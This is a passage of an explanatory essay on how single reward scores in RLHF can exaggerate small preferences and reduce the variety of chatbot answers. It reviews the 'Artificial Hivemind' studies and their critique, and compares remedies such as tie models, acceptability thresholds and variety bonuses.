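The correlations fall sharply in the middle column, but much of that fall would happen with any reward model. Among responses with nearly equal average ratings, the remaining differences are largely noise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2 points. If the true averages in the subset also have a standard deviation of 0.2, even a perfect reward model's scores would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured averages. When the researchers selected similarly rated responses within each prompt, reward models did almost as well as on the full set, though differences between prompts may have kept that correlation up.

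For the 60 most contested responses, the reward models' average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.32, depending on which of six measures of disagreement the researchers used. Five of the six gave 0.18 or less. This supports their claim that reward models do worse on contested responses, although 60 is a small sample.

Jiang and colleagues also say that reward models give diverging scores to responses that people like equally. Correlations can't establish this, because multiplying all the scores by ten would greatly affect training but leave the correlations unchanged. The gaps Zhang and colleagues measured are more direct evidence. The low correlation on the full set is still a concern, since it means reward models often rank open-ended responses differently than people do.

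### Are chatbots' answers already converging?

If training exaggerates small leads, chatbots should give much the same answers to open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from each language model and measured their similarity using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when texts are similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses score about 0.1. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

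Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They object that sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and a style, so they will be far more similar than unrelated texts. In their analysis, 20–32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with *different* ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-prompt pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains under the stricter comparison, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

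Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison of time to a river appeared in 80.5% of responses, and many other comparisons appeared less often. In the original study, the river appeared in 90% of responses and weaving in 3%. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

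Neither study shows that reward scores cause the convergence, which could also come from similar training text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's output, so reinforcement learning probably contributes to the convergence.

### What each remedy preserves

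Each of the main remedies keeps some information that a single score loses:

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model ties | That annotators see little difference | Whether both responses are good or both bad |
| Predict a distribution of scores | How much people disagree | Responses that divide people, if developers use it cautiously |
| Reward anything above an acceptability threshold | That several answers are acceptable | Differences in quality above the threshold |
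| Reward a varied set of answers | The presence of several answers in the output | Quality, if different wording counts as variety |

**Ties.** *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that if annotators can't call a tie, the learned scores misstate how strong the preferences are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to two older models that include ties. With $d = r_A - r_B$, the Rao–Kupper model is

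$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{-d}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{d}}$$

and a tie takes up the rest of the probability. The larger $\theta$ is, the more common ties are. In the Davidson model, the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions $e^{d/2} : e^{-d/2} : \nu$, where a larger $\nu$ means more ties.

Suppose annotators have a tie button, and 12% prefer Scratch, 8% prefer Python and 80% choose a tie. The fitted gap depends on how often the model predicts a tie between two *equally good* responses, a rate it learns from the whole dataset. The table shows the gap and Scratch's share after training with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

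| Predicted ties between equals | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.07, giving 66% | 0.12, giving 77% |
| 80% | 0.22, giving 90% | 0.40, giving 98% |

If ties are uncommon in the data overall, an 80% tie rate is strong evidence that the two scores are close. If ties are common, they add little evidence, and the Davidson model estimates the gap almost entirely from the 12-to-8 split among the remaining judgments, which is again 60–40. Modelling ties therefore reduces the problem but doesn't reliably remove it.

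**An acceptability threshold.** The previous section derived a target for each response from the probability that it is acceptable. If Scratch and Python both have a 0.98 probability of being acceptable, their scores are equal and training does not change their relative odds.

But small estimation errors can bring the problem back. If Python's estimate were 0.95 instead of 0.98, its log-odds score would be 0.95 lower, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1 the odds against it would be about 13,000 to 1. Developers can prevent this by giving the same reward to every response with a probability above, say, 0.9. Even using the probability itself as the reward would limit Scratch's share to 57%.

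A threshold preserves existing variety but doesn't add any. If the reference model suggests Scratch nine times out of ten, the trained model will too. The threshold also removes any reason to prefer an excellent answer to an adequate one, and developers have to collect separate judgments of each response. None of the papers discussed here tests such a threshold on a language model.

Developers can instead reward a set of answers for its variety. Suppose they sample two answers at a time and add one point if the two are different and both acceptable. A model that suggests Scratch with probability $p$ and Python otherwise earns this bonus with probability $2p(1-p)$. With the original score gap of 0.41 and no KL penalty, the best value of $p$ is 0.5 + 0.41/4, or about 0.60. A larger bonus would move it closer to 0.5.

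This approach needs several samples per prompt and a way to decide which answers differ in substance. Rewarding different wording could produce ten paraphrases of the same answer, such as "start with Scratch".

An experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues shows how hard variety is to measure. They reworded the metaphor prompt in five ways, without retraining the models, such as asking the chatbot to play a poet who avoids clichés. The poet wording raised the variety within each model by 66% on average, by one measure of embedding spread. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of responses that didn't fit any identified idea roughly doubled. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

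Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, and companies can add such instructions without users seeing them. After one sampling method failed to restore variety, an earlier version of *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that more general solutions had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is little evidence about the others. The current version presents both approaches as part of the solution.

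### When one good answer is enough

One argument for single scores is that most people ask a question once and want one good answer. A parent who is told to try Scratch gets good advice, and is no worse off if the chatbot rarely suggests Python. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also says that losing variety can help or harm, depending on the case.

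The argument for a single reward score works best for factual questions with several correct answers. If someone asks for one of Jupiter's moons, a chatbot can answer "Europa" every time and be right. If they ask for the four largest moons, the complete list is the single best answer, and a reward model can learn to prefer it. But if developers also use that reward model to grade answers, it might mark "Ganymede" down merely for being less popular. Someone using the chatbot to write a hundred quiz questions would also notice the same answers recurring.

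For advice, the argument holds if the popular answer suits everyone who asks, but it fails in the Pell Grant example, where the chatbot's usual answer leaves out what a minority needs. The chatbot can avoid this by covering both cases in one response or by asking a question first, and a single score can encourage either if annotators and judges value it. But the LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues tested scored responses to underspecified prompts 8.5 out of 10 on average when they covered several readings and 6.9 when they asked for clarification. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to ask less often, even when a short question would serve the user better.

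The argument for a single reward score is weakest for creative writing, where people often want several options and the value of an idea depends partly on how many others have had it. If a chatbot gives its most common answer 98% of the time, there is about an 82% chance that ten separate requests will all produce it. If it gives that answer 60% of the time, the chance is 0.6%. A pupil may be happy with a river metaphor, but a teacher who reads the same one in most of the class's poems will not be. Users can ask for something less obvious, but only if they know that the first answer was a common one.
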